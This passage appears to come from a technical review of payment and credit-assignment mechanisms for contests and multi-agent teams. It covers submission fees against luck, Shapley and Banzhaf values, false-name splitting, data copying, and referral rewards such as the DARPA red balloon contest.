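| Per-step rule, fresh runs and a fee of $61.78 | −$5.48 |

The last figure is indistinguishable from zero. Zanolini and Le point out that this result mainly checks their arithmetic, because they set the fee equal to the average winnings from luck and then simulated the noise they had assumed. When they replaced the normal noise with variation resampled from their real training runs, winnings from luck were between 2% lower and 3% higher than the formula predicts.

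An operator that breaks even on average still comes out ahead in 46% of contests. A fee of 1.5b reduces this to 13%, and a fee of 2b to 2%. The guarantee also holds only if the number of attempts is fixed in advance. With unlimited money and a fee of exactly b, an operator could keep submitting until it was ahead and then stop. Any fee above b prevents this.

Stopping operators from splitting real improvements takes a larger fee than stopping them from submitting useless changes. In the simulation, the fee that guarantees operators won't split improvements is $126.89, about twice b. The proof requires the sponsor to keep the fee even when it accepts the change.

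### What the fee costs

Honest participants pay the fee too. In the simulation, each earned $1,005 on average and paid $123.55 for two submissions, or about 12% of its earnings. The fee is hardest on participants with small improvements. At a fee of 1.5b, those who submit a real gain of less than 4.7 units lose money on average. A sponsor could refund the fee for accepted changes and charge $73.46 for rejected ones, but Zanolini and Le haven't proved that this version prevents splitting.

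The formula also needs an upper limit on the noise, but the operator writes the code that produces the noise. When the useless changes were twice as noisy as the sponsor had assumed, the operator made $10,036 despite the fee. In Zanolini and Le's own training experiments, the standard deviation of the noise ranged from 11.1 to 111.9 units depending on the training settings. A fee based on the highest value would be about $422, and two submissions would cost an honest participant 84% of its average earnings. Even operators with real improvements may want noisier code. In the simulated design, a change with a true gain of 20 units earns 42% more on average if its runs are twice as noisy. Zanolini and Le don't offer a way to enforce the limit, which makes this the weakest part of the proposal.

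The sponsor can also run out of money. The price curve caps total payments when scores are exact, but when scores are noisy, separately measured gains may not add up to the measured gain of the final solution. Zanolini and Le set the price so that payments would equal the budget on average. Even with the fees, the pot ended below zero in about 35% of simulated contests, and in 42% when they assumed less noise. The sponsor could shrink every payment to fit the pot, but then a later step by someone else could reduce what an operator had already earned. Setting a lower price or keeping a reserve would make a shortfall less likely but would also weaken incentives.

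The main alternative to a fee is to require a deposit and charge operators for negative results as well as paying them for positive ones, so that luck cancels out on average. But an operator with free identities can abandon one that owes money, so the deposit has to cover almost any loss. In the simulation, this required a deposit of about $3,260 for each accepted step, roughly twice what the step earned. Abernethy and Frongillo's contest also needs deposits, but repeated attempts are less of a problem there because the revealed test data gives the same update the same score every time.

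Somebody also has to run the tests. Acceptance takes three runs on each side and payment takes another three on each side, so an accepted change needs twelve runs and a rejected one needs six. The model includes no payment for this work and assumes that whoever does it reports the results honestly.

### Who controls the randomness

A fee for each submission doesn't discourage an operator's private attempts. In the NanoGPT speedrun, participants run their own code and post the logs as evidence, so they can choose how many runs to make and which logs to publish. The sponsor would have to rerun each submission for the fee to work as intended.

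Comparing a new run with a stored score causes a different problem, because each lucky run raises the score that later submissions have to beat. The Quantum-Safe Bitcoin challenge measured each submission once and compared it with the score that the current best had received when it was accepted. One participant resubmitted the best solution unchanged and observed that, with no minimum gain required, "any positive draw promotes", so a copy could become the new best by luck alone. If none of the submitted changes has any effect, the first has a 1/2 chance of acceptance, but after r others the chance is only 1/(r + 2), since a new run has to beat every earlier one. An operator who submits many copies can therefore make it harder for honest improvements to pass. Rerunning the current best for every comparison prevents this.

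Even a score with no random variation can depend on luck if the operator can influence the test. In the contest that Long and colleagues describe, the scoring program tests each circuit on 9,024 inputs derived from the circuit's own description. An operator can get new inputs without changing what the circuit does by adding operations that cancel each other out. If a circuit fails on a fraction ε of all inputs, its chance of passing a given test is about (1 − ε)^9024. At an error rate of 0.1%, passing would take about 8,300 attempts on average, which is easy for a computer. At 1%, it would take more than 2^128, which is impossible in practice.

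According to Zanolini and Le, 19 of 400 accepted submissions in that contest changed the test inputs without improving the circuit. They recommend choosing the inputs after submission, using randomness that the operator can't influence. Long and colleagues checked how much this distorted the results by testing a sample of the accepted circuits on the same 50,000 inputs. The circuits were right almost every time, and correcting the scores for the remaining errors barely changed the recorded progress.

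## Dividing credit within a team

Under the per-step rule, an operator's pay can depend on whether it submits before or after a rival whose work complements its own. Team members often work on one result at the same time, so there may be no order on which to base their pay. The Shapley value avoids this problem by averaging each member's contribution over every order in which the team could have formed.

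Suppose a buyer would pay $200 for a planner's work alone, $300 for a coder's alone and $900 for both together. If the planner joins first, it adds $200 and the coder adds the other $700. If the coder joins first, it adds $300 and the planner adds $600. Averaged over the two orders, the planner adds $400 and the coder adds $500.

For a team of n members, let v(S) be the value of what a group S could produce without the others. Member i gets

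φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ],

where the sum covers every group S that leaves out i. The first factor is the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of S join before i.

Shapley proved in 1953 that this is the only rule with all of the following four properties. It pays out exactly what the whole team is worth, pays the same to members whose contributions are interchangeable, and pays nothing to a member who never adds anything. For two projects combined, it pays each member the sum of what that member would get for each project separately. An idle account therefore earns nothing under this rule, whereas equal shares rewarded it in the testing case.

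### Shapley credit for language-model agents

A team of language-model agents usually gets one score for its joint output, but training needs a signal for each agent. Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?*, propose using Shapley values to divide the score. In their running example, a planner proposes the steps of a data analysis, a database agent writes the queries, and an analyst interprets the results. The method would estimate the value of each possible group of agents by rerunning the task with a fixed stand-in for each missing agent and scoring the result. If the full team scores 0.85, the three credits add up to 0.85, and an agent that makes the team worse can get negative credit. The paper includes no experiments. The number of groups to score doubles with each added agent, from 8 with three agents to 1,024 with ten.

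*Shapley-Coop* (Hua, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses Shapley values to set payments between agents that each pursue their own reward. In its simplest test, one agent has to pull a lever, losing 1, so that another can open a door and gain 10. The joint gain is 9, and neither agent can gain anything alone, so each should end up with 4.5. The agent at the door therefore pays the other 5.5.

The agents estimate these shares themselves and then negotiate, which leaves room for error. The printed formula for settling payments after a task uses an agent's contribution to the full team instead of its contribution to each smaller group. In the lever example, the whole gain of 9 disappears if either agent leaves, so each agent could claim all of it under that formula.

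### How splitting raises a Shapley share

Now suppose a $900 job needs both the planner and the coder, so each gets $450. The coder's operator then splits the coding between two accounts, one for the front end and one for the back end. The job now needs three accounts, so each gets $300. The operator's pay rises to $600 for the same work, and the planner loses $150.

This happens because, when every account is necessary, the last one to join adds the entire value. If an operator controls one of two accounts, its account joins last in half of the possible orders. If it controls two of three, one of its accounts joins last in two thirds of them.

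In general, if a job needs n members, each gets 1/n of the pay. If one of them splits into k necessary accounts, there are n + k − 1 accounts and the operator holds k of them, so its pay rises by a factor of

nk/(n + k − 1).

| Necessary members | Split into 2 accounts | 3 accounts | 10 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.50 | 1.82 |
| 5 | 1.67 | 2.14 | 3.57 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 2.50 | 5.26 |

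A member of a large team can almost double its pay by adding one account. As it adds more, its share approaches the whole payment. Each new account adds less than the last, however, so a charge per account would eventually stop the splitting.

Burnat and Davidson turn the two-member example into a theorem that no rule can both pay every reported identity exactly its Shapley value and be false-name-proof. This holds even if a group's value is always 0 or 1 and adding a member never lowers it. The theorem doesn't rule out false-name-proof rules that pay something other than the Shapley value or compute credit for something other than reported identities.

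*Coalitional Games in Open Anonymous Environments* (Yokoo, Conitzer and colleagues, 2005) shows that splitting can be profitable under any rule that pays out the full value and pays interchangeable accounts equally. Such a rule must pay 1/2 each to two necessary accounts and 1/3 each to three, so an agent that splits one of two necessary accounts into two raises its share from 1/2 to 2/3 if both new accounts are necessary. To prevent this, a rule has to leave some money unpaid or use information beyond what each group of accounts is worth.

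Yokoo and colleagues also suggest that operators might struggle to find a profitable split, because deciding whether one exists is NP-complete. This is weak protection, since the result concerns the hardest cases and an operator with a necessary job can see without calculation that it can split the job in two.

### Which splits are profitable

Not every split pays. What matters is the *synergy* between the two parts, meaning what they add together minus the sum of what each would add without the other. If the operator has one teammate, working through all the orders gives a simple formula for the gain from splitting in two:

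gain = (synergy with the teammate present − synergy without the teammate) / 6.

The table applies it to three versions of the $900 job.

| What the job needs | Synergy without teammate | Synergy with teammate | Pay with one account | Pay with two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both parts and the teammate | $0 | $900 | $450 | $600 |
| Any one of the three | −$900 | $0 | $450 | $600 |
| The teammate and either part | $0 | −$900 | $450 | $300 |

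When the job needs the teammate and only one of the two parts, splitting loses money and merging gains it. Two people who each owned one part would get $150 each, but they could get $450 together by posing as one account. In larger teams, synergy counts in favour of splitting when more than half of the other members are present, and against it when fewer than half are.

An operator can gain by splitting ordinary training data across accounts, even though the batches overlap rather than complement each other. Suppose a model is worth $600 when trained on one batch, $800 on two and $900 on three. An operator with two batches gets $550, and a rival with one gets $350. If the operator puts its batches in separate accounts, the three accounts are alike and get $300 each, so the operator's total rises to $600. The operator's two batches overlap heavily when they are the only data, but less of that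 overlap matters once the rival's batch is included.

Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful Group Shapley Value*, call this a shell company attack. They prove that, for data drawn from one source, splitting raises the expected total whenever the average value U(s) of s data points satisfies

U(s + 3) − 3U(s + 2) + 3U(s + 1) − U(s) > 0.

The overlap between data points therefore matters less as the dataset grows, which is common when a model's performance levels off. The paper also demonstrates the attack on an image generator trained on the logos of four brands, with 30 images each. Splitting each of the Google and Sprite sets into groups of 20 and 10 raised both brands' total shares of the credit. Both got more credit than Vodafone even for images generated in response to a request for a Vodafone logo.

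Copying is the case in which any one of the three is enough. *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games* (Han, Wooldridge and colleagues, 2020) proves that copying one's own data once never lowers one's total Shapley payment if contributions have diminishing returns. In the paper's example, an owner's data adds 3 if it comes first among three owners, 2 on average if it comes second and 1 if it comes last, so its Shapley value is the average of these, 2. With one copy, the owner gets 7/3. As the owner adds copies, it becomes almost certain that one of them comes first, and the total approaches 3, which is what the data would be worth if nobody else had any.

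This conflicts with Yang and colleagues' argument for Shapley credit, which is that duplicating another agent's work earns almost nothing. That is true of an agent that can only repeat what another has written, since it has nothing to repeat when the other is absent. But two agents that run the same model can often do the same work independently, and the Shapley value then gives each half the credit.

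### The Banzhaf value

The *Banzhaf value* also averages a member's contributions, but it gives every group of other members the same weight. If a $900 job needs two members, each adds $900 to the group containing the other member and nothing to the empty group, so each gets $450. If one operator splits into two accounts and the job needs all three accounts, each account adds $900 to only one of four possible groups and gets $225, so the operator still gets $450 in total. With three accounts the operator would get $337.50, and with four it would get $225.

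Each new necessary account halves everyone's credit, because a random group of the others is then half as likely to be complete. An operator who splits one account into two therefore has twice as many accounts, each earning half as much, and the total stays the same. Han and colleagues note that under the Banzhaf value, merging two accounts or splitting one into two never changes their total, whatever the job. Exact copies also bring no gain, since k identical accounts together earn k/2^(k−1) times what one account would earn, the same factor as under the halving rule for bug reports.

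This neutrality does not extend to three accounts. Suppose the operator's work has three parts, and the job needs the teammate and any two of those parts. With one account, the operator gets $450. With a separate account for each part, each account adds $900 to two of the eight possible groups of the other accounts and earns $225, so the operator gets $675. The Banzhaf value is therefore not false-name-proof in general.

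It isn't budget-balanced either. Averaging members' contributions over groups doesn't guarantee that the payments add up to the value of the whole team. Averaging over orders does, because the contributions in each order add up to that value. Three necessary accounts get $675 of the $900 in total, and ten would get less than $18 in total. In the example with three parts, the teammate gets $450, so the buyer would pay $1,125 for a $900 job.

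A buyer could rescale these raw payments to add up to $900, but that would restore the original problem. Three necessary accounts would get $300 each, and the operator with two of them would again get $600.

### Paying for skills instead of accounts

If credit goes to skills or components instead of accounts, agents gain nothing by using false names, but they can gain by hiding a component. In the earlier example of a $600 product that needs C and either A or B, the owner of A and B gains $100 by hiding A.

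One solution from Yokoo and colleagues requires that nobody can gain by hiding a skill and that no group could earn more by leaving. In the example, it pays the whole $600 to C, so the owner of A and B gains nothing by hiding either one. But for some jobs, no rule meets both requirements.

*Anonymity-proof Shapley Value* (Ohta, Conitzer and colleagues, 2008) presents a version that always exists. It computes each skill's Shapley value once, using the full list of skills that anyone might have, and treats these values as fixed weights. When only some of the skills are present, it divides the value they produce in proportion to their weights. In the example, the weights of A, B and C are 100, 100 and 400. An operator that reports both A and B gets 200/600 of $600, or $200. If it hides A, it gets 100/500 of $600, or $120.

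The same reasoning works for any job. Hiding a skill removes the same weight from the operator's skills and from the total, so it can only lower the operator's share. It also never increases the amount to be divided.

Fixed weights make the split somewhat less fair. If only B and C turn up, B gets $120 and C gets $480, even though the product needs both. Ohta and colleagues prove that some unfairness is unavoidable, because a rule that pays out everything and never rewards hiding must sometimes pay for a skill that adds nothing to the skills present. In their tests on random jobs with 3 to 12 skills, the fixed weights moved about 10% of the money compared with ordinary Shapley values.

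The designer also has to know in advance every possible skill and the value of every combination. The theory assumes that operators can't claim skills they lack, and that no two accounts can supply the same skill. It could suit a team with a fixed list of roles, but copying an agent violates the second assumption because both copies have the same skills.

### Penalties for similar data

Other repairs deal with copying directly. In the data market that Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar (2019) design in *A Marketplace for Data*, buyers pay for better predictions and the market divides the money among the sellers of the data. It multiplies each seller's Shapley value by

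e^(−λ × total similarity to all other data),

where similarity runs from 0 to 1. With λ = ln 2, each exact copy on the market halves a seller's pay.

Suppose two sellers offer identical data worth $900. Without the penalty, each gets $450, and either could raise this to $600 by selling a copy from a second account. With the penalty, each gets $225, and a seller who adds a copy earns $75 from each of two accounts, or $150 in total.

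Agarwal and colleagues prove that such a penalty resists copying exactly when making c extra copies always cuts the fraction of its Shapley value that each copy keeps by a factor of at least c + 1. This amounts to the halving condition for bug reports, and it has the same drawback for honest duplicates. If ten sellers each have data that is 50% similar to everyone else's, each keeps about 4% of its Shapley value. Agarwal and colleagues also prove that, when sellers are anonymous, no rule can both resist copying and pay out the full amount.

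The guarantee covers only sellers who copy their own data. If one seller has data worth $900 and a newcomer copies it, both get $225. The newcomer is paid without adding any new data, and the original seller loses three quarters of its pay. *Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* (2019) describes the penalty as a heuristic. The penalty also does not stop an operator from dividing its data into dissimilar parts.

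### Adding up credit for individual items

To stop shell company attacks, Lee and colleagues compute a Shapley value for each data point and pay each owner the total for its points. If each batch in the earlier example counts as one data point, each is worth $300, and the operator with two batches gets $600 whether it uses one account or two. Lee and colleagues prove that this is the only rule that keeps versions of Shapley's four properties and pays a group the same amount no matter how the other data is divided among accounts.

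The rule removes the gain by paying everyone as if they had already split. So the rival with one batch gets $300 even when the operator is honest, instead of the $350 it would get if each owner counted as one member.

Stable totals are also useful when nobody is cheating. In a test on medical records, young, middle-aged or old patients could rank as the most valuable by ordinary group Shapley values, depending on which other characteristics defined the groups. Young patients always ranked first by the sums.

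Computing the value of every subset of the data is impossible for large datasets, so Lee and colleagues developed an approximation. The number of subsets it must evaluate grows only slightly faster than the number of data points, though each evaluation may require training a model.

The rule needs a fixed list of items, which makes it harder to use for agents' work. A data point is a natural item, but an operator can split a function, a message or a step into smaller ones, or add items by copying. Lee and colleagues suggest removing duplicates first, and say that no general method yet resists both copying and splitting.

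### Grouping contributions before computing credit

Burnat and Davidson's payment rule, which uses *quotient semivalues*, removes duplicates before computing credit. It groups contributions that appear to be the same, based on evidence such as similarity, file fingerprints or records of origin, and keeps one representative of each group. It then computes credit as if each group were a team member. For this it can use any semivalue, a family of averages that includes the Shapley and Banzhaf values. Finally, it divides each group's credit among the accounts in that group.

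Operators gain nothing from false names if the manipulation leaves the groups and their representatives unchanged and an operator's accounts together get the same share of each group's credit as a single account would. If these conditions fail, the possible gain depends on how much credit moves to new groups, how much the values of existing groups change, how much the operator's share within its groups grows, and how accurate the estimates are.

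Burnat and Davidson tested the method on simulated data with eight providers, each with 60 examples. One provider either split its examples among three accounts without overlap or submitted copies through two accounts. The table shows that provider's total pay as a multiple of what it would earn honestly under the same rule, averaged over 50 runs.

| Manipulation | Shapley over accounts | Raw Banzhaf over accounts | Grouped by similarity, then Shapley | Grouped by true owner, then Shapley |
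|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean split into three | 1.60 | 0.93 | 1.61 | 1.00 |
| Exact copies | 1.74 | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Near-copies | 1.74 | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

As expected, grouping by similarity removes the gain from copying but has no effect on a clean split. A rule that knows the true owners gives 1.00 for a clean split almost by definition, because it puts the accounts back together. The formula nk/(n + k − 1), which assumes that all eight providers are necessary, gives 2.40 for a split into three, so it overstates the gain for data like this.

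Wrong groupings can make the method worse than no defence. With ordinary Shapley values, the gain from near-copies was 1.71. When Burnat and Davidson added false links between independent providers, the gain rose to 1.89 at a rate of 20% and 2.46 at 40%. Losing 40% of the true links did far less damage, raising the gain only to 1.13.

False links do so much harm because this version of the rule divides each group's credit equally among its accounts, the same method that failed in the testing case. If the operator and one independent provider end up in the same group, the operator can raise its share from a half to two thirds by adding a second account. In another set of runs with 20% false links, dividing the credit according to the number of distinct items each account supplied reduced the gain from 1.80 to 1.38. But this requires a fixed way to decide who owns an item that several accounts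 have submitted.

The right similarity threshold also depends on the data. On news articles, a threshold of 0.90 removed the gain from near-copies, but at 0.95 the copies no longer counted as similar and the gain returned. On one set of photographs, thresholds from 0.90 upwards all worked. Burnat and Davidson developed a way to predict the safe range from the data. On a new set of images, it correctly predicted that thresholds of 0.80 and above would work and 0.75 would not. However, they made the near-copies by adding small random changes to the numbers that represent each item. An operator with a language model could rewrite a text much more thoroughly, so the results probably overstate how well similarity would catch determined copying.

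### Sub-agents that need each other

Sub-agents usually do different parts of a task, and the result often depends on every part. Splitting is then especially profitable under the Shapley value, and a similarity check would not group the sub-agents because their work differs.

Suppose a $900 job needs two operators, who would get $450 each if the buyer computed Shapley values for operators. One uses a single agent. The other uses an orchestrator and three sub-agents, all of them necessary. If the buyer computes Shapley values for agents instead, the operator with four agents gets $720 and the other gets $180.

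This can happen without any intent to cheat, but it also gives operators a reason to divide work that they should keep together. If the extra handovers between agents cut the value of the result to $700, the operator with four agents would still get $560, more than the $450 it would earn with one agent. The buyer would have a worse product, and the other operator would get only $140.

If the buyer can tell which agents belong together, it should treat an orchestrator and everything it starts as one member of the team. Each operator in the example then gets $450 however many agents it runs, and can divide that among them as it likes. As with Duru's shares of computing time, an operator can defeat this rule by registering its sub-agents as independent agents.

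If the buyer can't link the agents, it can still define the roles before work starts and fix a weight for each. An operator then gets the same pay whether it fills a role with one agent or twenty. The buyer must list the roles and estimate what they are worth together, which is realistic for routine data analysis but much less so for open-ended research, where part of the work is finding out what the job needs.

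## Paying for delegation, referral and earlier work

An operator can contribute to a job indirectly by finding a specialist, passing on a request or publishing a result that later work uses. A buyer may want to pay for these contributions, but a rule that rewards an operator for bringing in a helper also rewards it for creating a fake one.

In 2009 the US defence research agency DARPA offered $40,000 to the first team to locate ten red weather balloons around the country. Pickard, Rahwan and colleagues (2010), in *Time Critical Social Mobilization*, report that the winning team, from MIT, found all ten in under nine hours. According to *A Survey of Incentives and Mechanism Design for Human Computation Systems* (2016), the team's terms for each balloon were $2,000 to the finder, $1,000 to whoever had invited the finder, $500 to whoever had invited that person, and so on by halves. The total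 stays below $4,000 per balloon however long the chain is, so the prize was certain to cover all ten balloons.

Babaioff, Dobzinski and colleagues (2011) point out in *On Bitcoin and Red Balloons* that every new searcher competes with the people already searching nearby, so without payments for invitations, people would have had little reason to tell others about the search.

But a finder who invites a second account of its own and reports the balloon from that account collects $2,000 + $1,000 = $3,000. With a chain of k accounts, it collects $4,000 × (1 − 1/2^k). Inviters can do the same, since someone who invites the finder through a second account gets $1,000 + $500 = $1,500 instead of $1,000.

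*Simple sybil-proof mechanisms for multi-level marketing* (Drucker and Fleischer, 2012) describes two harms from such attacks. The buyer pays more than it intended. The people above the attacker are also further from the recruits below, so they earn less and have less reason to recruit. In the balloon scheme, a finder's extra account cuts the real inviter's pay from $1,000 to $500.

### Lower rewards for longer chains

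One fix is to pay everyone less as the chain gets longer, and Tang and Zhang (2023) work out how much less in *Collusion-proof And Sybil-proof Reward Mechanisms For Query Incentive Networks*. Suppose each inviter still gets half as much as the person they invited. A finder who adds one fake account then collects 1.5 times the finder's reward for the longer chain. To remove the gain, each extra link has to cut the finder's reward by at least a third.

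| People in the chain | Finder, original rule | Total, original rule | Finder, repaired rule | Finder's inviter, repaired rule | Total, repaired rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 | – | $2,000 |
| 2 | $2,000 | $3,000 | $1,333 | $667 | $2,000 |
| 3 | $2,000 | $3,500 | $889 | $444 | $1,556 |
| 5 | $2,000 | $3,875 | $395 | $198 | $765 |

A lone finder who adds an account now gets $1,333 + $667, which is still $2,000. *Sybil-proof Answer Querying Mechanism* (2020) proposed rules of this kind and proved that they are Sybil-proof whatever other participants do.

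The repaired rule lowers the buyer's payments but removes much of the finder's incentive to search. A finder who is fifth in a chain earns $395 for a balloon, compared with $2,000 under the original rule. Any Sybil-proof rule that pays everyone on the chain must reduce the finder's reward as the chain gets longer. Otherwise, a finder could add a fake account and collect at least the same reward plus the payment to that account.

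The repaired rule also rewards people for hiding their helpers. If all three members of a chain let the first one report the balloon, they have $2,000 to share instead of $1,556. Tang and Zhang prove that no rule can prevent both manipulations and still pay everyone on a chain of three or more. Suppose one participant turns into two accounts, and each of those positions then turns into two. The middle position in the resulting chain of three gets counted twice, so a Sybil-proof rule must pay the single participant at least

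first + 2 × middle + last.

To stop three people from posing as one, the rule must pay a single participant no more than the combined payments to the first, middle and last people. The middle person therefore gets nothing.

A buyer can also stop paying for indirect invitations. *Sybil-proof Mechanisms in Query Incentive Networks* (2013) constructs a Sybil-proof rule for a single chain that pays only the finder and the finder's inviter. The rule pays nobody beyond the first h links, and its expected cost grows with the square of h.

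### When a false name has to buy something

Accounts in the balloon contest were free. Emek, Karidi and colleagues (2011), in *Mechanisms for Multi-Level Marketing*, study sellers who reward customers for bringing in other customers, so every false name has to buy the product. They show that rules that shrink the reward by a fixed factor at each step are the only ones with three convenient properties:

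- Rewards from separate groups of recruits add up.
- A customer's reward depends only on the rewards of the people it recruited directly.
- Credit for a sale depends only on how many steps away the buyer is.

Customers can game these rules with false names even when every name must buy the product. Suppose the product costs $200 and the seller returns up to $100 per sale, with $50 for the buyer's recruiter, $25 for the recruiter's recruiter and so on. A customer with ten direct recruits earns $500. If that customer first buys a second copy under a false name and recruits all ten people through it, the false name earns $500 and the original name earns $300, made up of $50 for the false name's purchase and $25 for each of the ten. Subtracting $200 for the second copy leaves $600, a gain of $100. With n recruits the gain is $25n − $150, so the false name is profitable for anyone with more than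 six recruits.

Emek and colleagues prove that rules other than halving have this problem too. Their theorem covers rules that spend at most a fixed share of sales, base each customer's reward only on the people below them, and let that reward grow without limit even if everyone has few direct recruits. If such a rule resists splitting, it can't guarantee recruiters any fixed fraction of what even their least-rewarded recruit earns. Someone who brings in a very good recruiter may therefore get very little for it.

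The simplest solution is to pay a fixed fee for each direct recruit and nothing for the people those recruits bring in. A false name then brings in at most one fee, which is less than the price of the product. But customers then have no reason to look for people who will recruit many others.

Referral rewards are also easier to game when they don't require a purchase. *Towards a Fair Allocation of Rewards in Multi-Level Marketing* (Rahwan, Naroditskiy and colleagues, 2014) describes how Dropbox gave 500 MB of free storage to both the inviter and the new user. If accounts are free, a user can collect such a reward repeatedly by inviting fake friends. The paper proposes using the Shapley value, which divides the value of each new user equally among that user and everyone above them in the referral chain. This is fairer to indirect recruiters, but someone who adds an extra account to the chain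 gets an extra share.

Emek and colleagues also construct a rule that resists every split and puts no upper limit on rewards. It first counts how many complete levels of recruits a customer has, where a complete level means two recruits, each with two recruits of their own, and so on. It then pays the customer upfront the most they could have made under this count by buying extra copies. In the example, a customer with 100 direct recruits who recruit nobody would get $100 in total, compared with $5,000 under the halving rule. Emek and colleagues acknowledge that the rule is hard to explain and leaves many referrals unpaid.

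Their simpler alternative pays by fixed fractions but ignores each customer's largest branch. The customer with ten direct recruits gets $450, and a false name placed above that customer earns nothing because it has only one branch. But a customer with a single recruit gets nothing, even if that recruit brings in thousands of people. And the rule protects the seller only if an operator keeps all its real recruits under one of its names.

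Lv and Moscibroda (2015), in *Fair and Resilient Incentive Tree Mechanisms*, extend the theory to participants who contribute different amounts and offer two families of rules. The first has no limit on rewards, but operators can gain by using false names and contributing more at the same time. The second prevents this but limits what anyone can earn. They prove that no rule can prevent such gains and leave rewards unlimited while keeping the other properties they want.

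### Passing a request to competitors

Babaioff and colleagues study a case in which passing on information reduces the sender's chance of being paid. A Bitcoin transaction can carry a fee for the first computer that authorises it, so a computer that hears about the transaction has a reason to keep it secret.

In Babaioff and colleagues' model, the sender of a transaction informs a few starting computers, each at the top of its own tree. Every informed computer can pass the transaction to the computers directly below it, and can add false names to the chain first. All informed computers are equally likely to win, however many names they use. The researchers prove that if the trees have at least three levels, no Sybil-proof reward scheme can make passing the transaction on honestly a computer's best choice regardless of what the others do.

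They avoid this problem by relying on competition. Their scheme sets a maximum chain length and pays nothing for longer chains. Each computer that passed on the transaction gets a small reward. The winner gets the basic fee of 1, plus the small reward for its own place and for every unused place in the chain. For example, if the maximum is ten, the small reward is 0.1 and the third computer in a chain wins, it gets 1.8 and the two before it get 0.1 each, for a total of 2. The winner has no reason to add names because the scheme already pays it for the unused places.

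A computer that adds a false name before passing on the transaction uses up a place in the chain, so the transaction reaches fewer computers. Suppose each computer has three others below it and the chain has room for three more levels. The transaction reaches 3 + 9 + 27 = 39 computers if the computer passes it on honestly, but only 3 + 9 = 12 if it adds one false name. The false name would raise its reward from 0.1 to 0.2 if one of the computers below it won, but far fewer of them would be competing on its behalf. Passing the transaction on honestly is better for the computer if there are enough competitors elsewhere.

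The guarantee is weaker because of that condition. Babaioff and colleagues show that honest passing survives when participants repeatedly rule out strategies that are never better than some alternative, and that it is the only strategy left under one order of elimination. The proof needs at least three computers below each one and, in the example, 33 starting computers. A combined version needs only 15 starting computers and pays at most 3 on average, three times the basic fee. With 15, however, it is guaranteed to reach only 8/15 of the network, and it needs 70 to reach 90%.

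The scheme suits a network whose shape the designer knows. It is less suitable for AI agents that can choose how many others to contact, and the proof fails if extra names increase an operator's chance of winning.

### Naming earlier work

The per-step rule does not pay for earlier work that others build on, and a sponsor who wants to pay for it faces the same problem. In an example from Zanolini and Le, one change adds 1 unit to a score. Three later changes by other people add 4 units each, but would have added only 1 each without the first change. At $100 per unit, the owner of the first change earns $100, although 9 of the 12 later units depended on it.

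A sponsor could ask contributors to name the work they used and pay the people they name. Zanolini and Le prove a strict limit on such payments. Suppose Ben's submission names an earlier one by Ana. Let a be the change in Ana's pay because of this, and b the change in Ben's. The same record could come from either of two situations:

- Ana and Ben are separate operators, and Ben really used Ana's work. If honesty is not to cost Ben more than hiding the debt would, then b ≥ −h, where h is the cost of hiding it.
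- One operator owns both accounts, and the later work owes nothing to the earlier. If the false claim is not to be profitable, then a + b ≤ f, where f is the cost of making it.

The payments depend only on the record, so a and b are the same in both situations. Combining the two conditions gives

a ≤ f − b ≤ f + h.

If hiding a debt carries an expected penalty of $20 and a false claim forfeits a $30 deposit, being named can raise Ana's pay by at most $50. A rule can reach that limit and still meet both conditions by taking $20 from Ben and adding $30 from the sponsor. If neither lie is penalized, being named can't raise her pay at all.

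The proof holds for any payment formula and timing, so a cleverer formula won't help. The sponsor has to make lying more expensive, get a trusted party to certify who used what, or pay for something it can measure without asking.

### Measuring dependence by removal

Zanolini and Le propose a *royalty* based on measurement. After the contest, verifiers remove changes from the final solution and score what is left. Suppose the score is 5 with both Ana's change and Ben's, 1 with only Ana's, 1 with only Ben's and 0 with neither. The interaction between the two changes is

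5 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 3 units.

Ben came second, so under the per-step rule he earned $400 for raising the score from 1 to 5. At $100 per unit, the interaction is worth $300, and he pays half of it, $150, to Ana. In the example with three later changes, each has the same interaction with the first, so the owner of the first change ends up with $550 and the other owners keep $250 each.

The later contributor has to pay the royalty. If the sponsor paid it, an operator could split a change worth 6 units into two halves worth 1 unit each alone and 6 together, then submit them from two accounts. This would create an interaction of 4 units and earn the operator a $200 royalty for no extra progress. When the later contributor pays, the $200 only moves between the operator's own accounts.

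The earlier contributor's share of each interaction, whether a gain or a loss, has to be one half. With any other share, an operator can profit by splitting a change and submitting the parts at different times. Suppose that, in combination with a rival's change, one part of an operator's change adds $10 of value and the other part loses $10, so the two interactions cancel out. Suppose also that the earlier contributor's share is 30% and the later contributor takes the rest. The operator submits the harmful part before the rival's change and bears $3 of the loss, then submits the helpful part afterwards and receives $7 of the gain, for a profit of $4. If the earlier contributor's share is 70%, the operator makes the same profit by submitting the parts in the opposite order. If the share is 50%, it gains $5 and loses $5 in either order.

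Zanolini and Le prove that no other royalty formula of this type has this property, even if the share varies with the size of the interaction. With equal shares, an operator's pay doesn't depend on who came first, and splitting a change doesn't alter its total interaction with anyone else's. Each operator receives the Shapley value of its changes, so the number of accounts that submitted them doesn't affect its pay.

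The drawback is that earlier contributors also bear half the loss from any conflict. If a later change works badly with Ana's, her earnings fall, which could not happen under the per-step rule. A version that ignores conflicts protects her but makes some ways of splitting the work profitable again. Zanolini and Le prove that no royalty of this type can avoid both problems. Operators also need to leave a deposit, since royalties can exceed what they earned.

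### Where removal fails

The royalty assumes that every combination of changes still works and has an exact score, and that changes interact only in pairs. Zanolini and Le tested whether earlier work can be removed on better.codes, the contest to improve a proved security bound. They used 24 pairs, each made up of a contributor's earlier work and a later proof. Every later proof built with the earlier work in place. When they removed that work, 22 builds failed and two ran out of time. The later proofs use results from the earlier work, so they have no working version without it.

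This was one contest, and mathematical proofs may be an unusually hard case. Removal did work in Zanolini and Le's experiments on training a language model, where the changes were settings such as model size. But the scores were too noisy to distinguish any of the interactions from zero. Zanolini and Le estimate that measuring an interaction of 1% of the score would take about 132 runs.

If no royalty is owed when removing an earlier change breaks later code, a later contributor can avoid paying by writing code that breaks without that change. The sponsor could instead treat such code as completely dependent on the earlier change, but then a trivial component that the code calls could earn as much as an important one.

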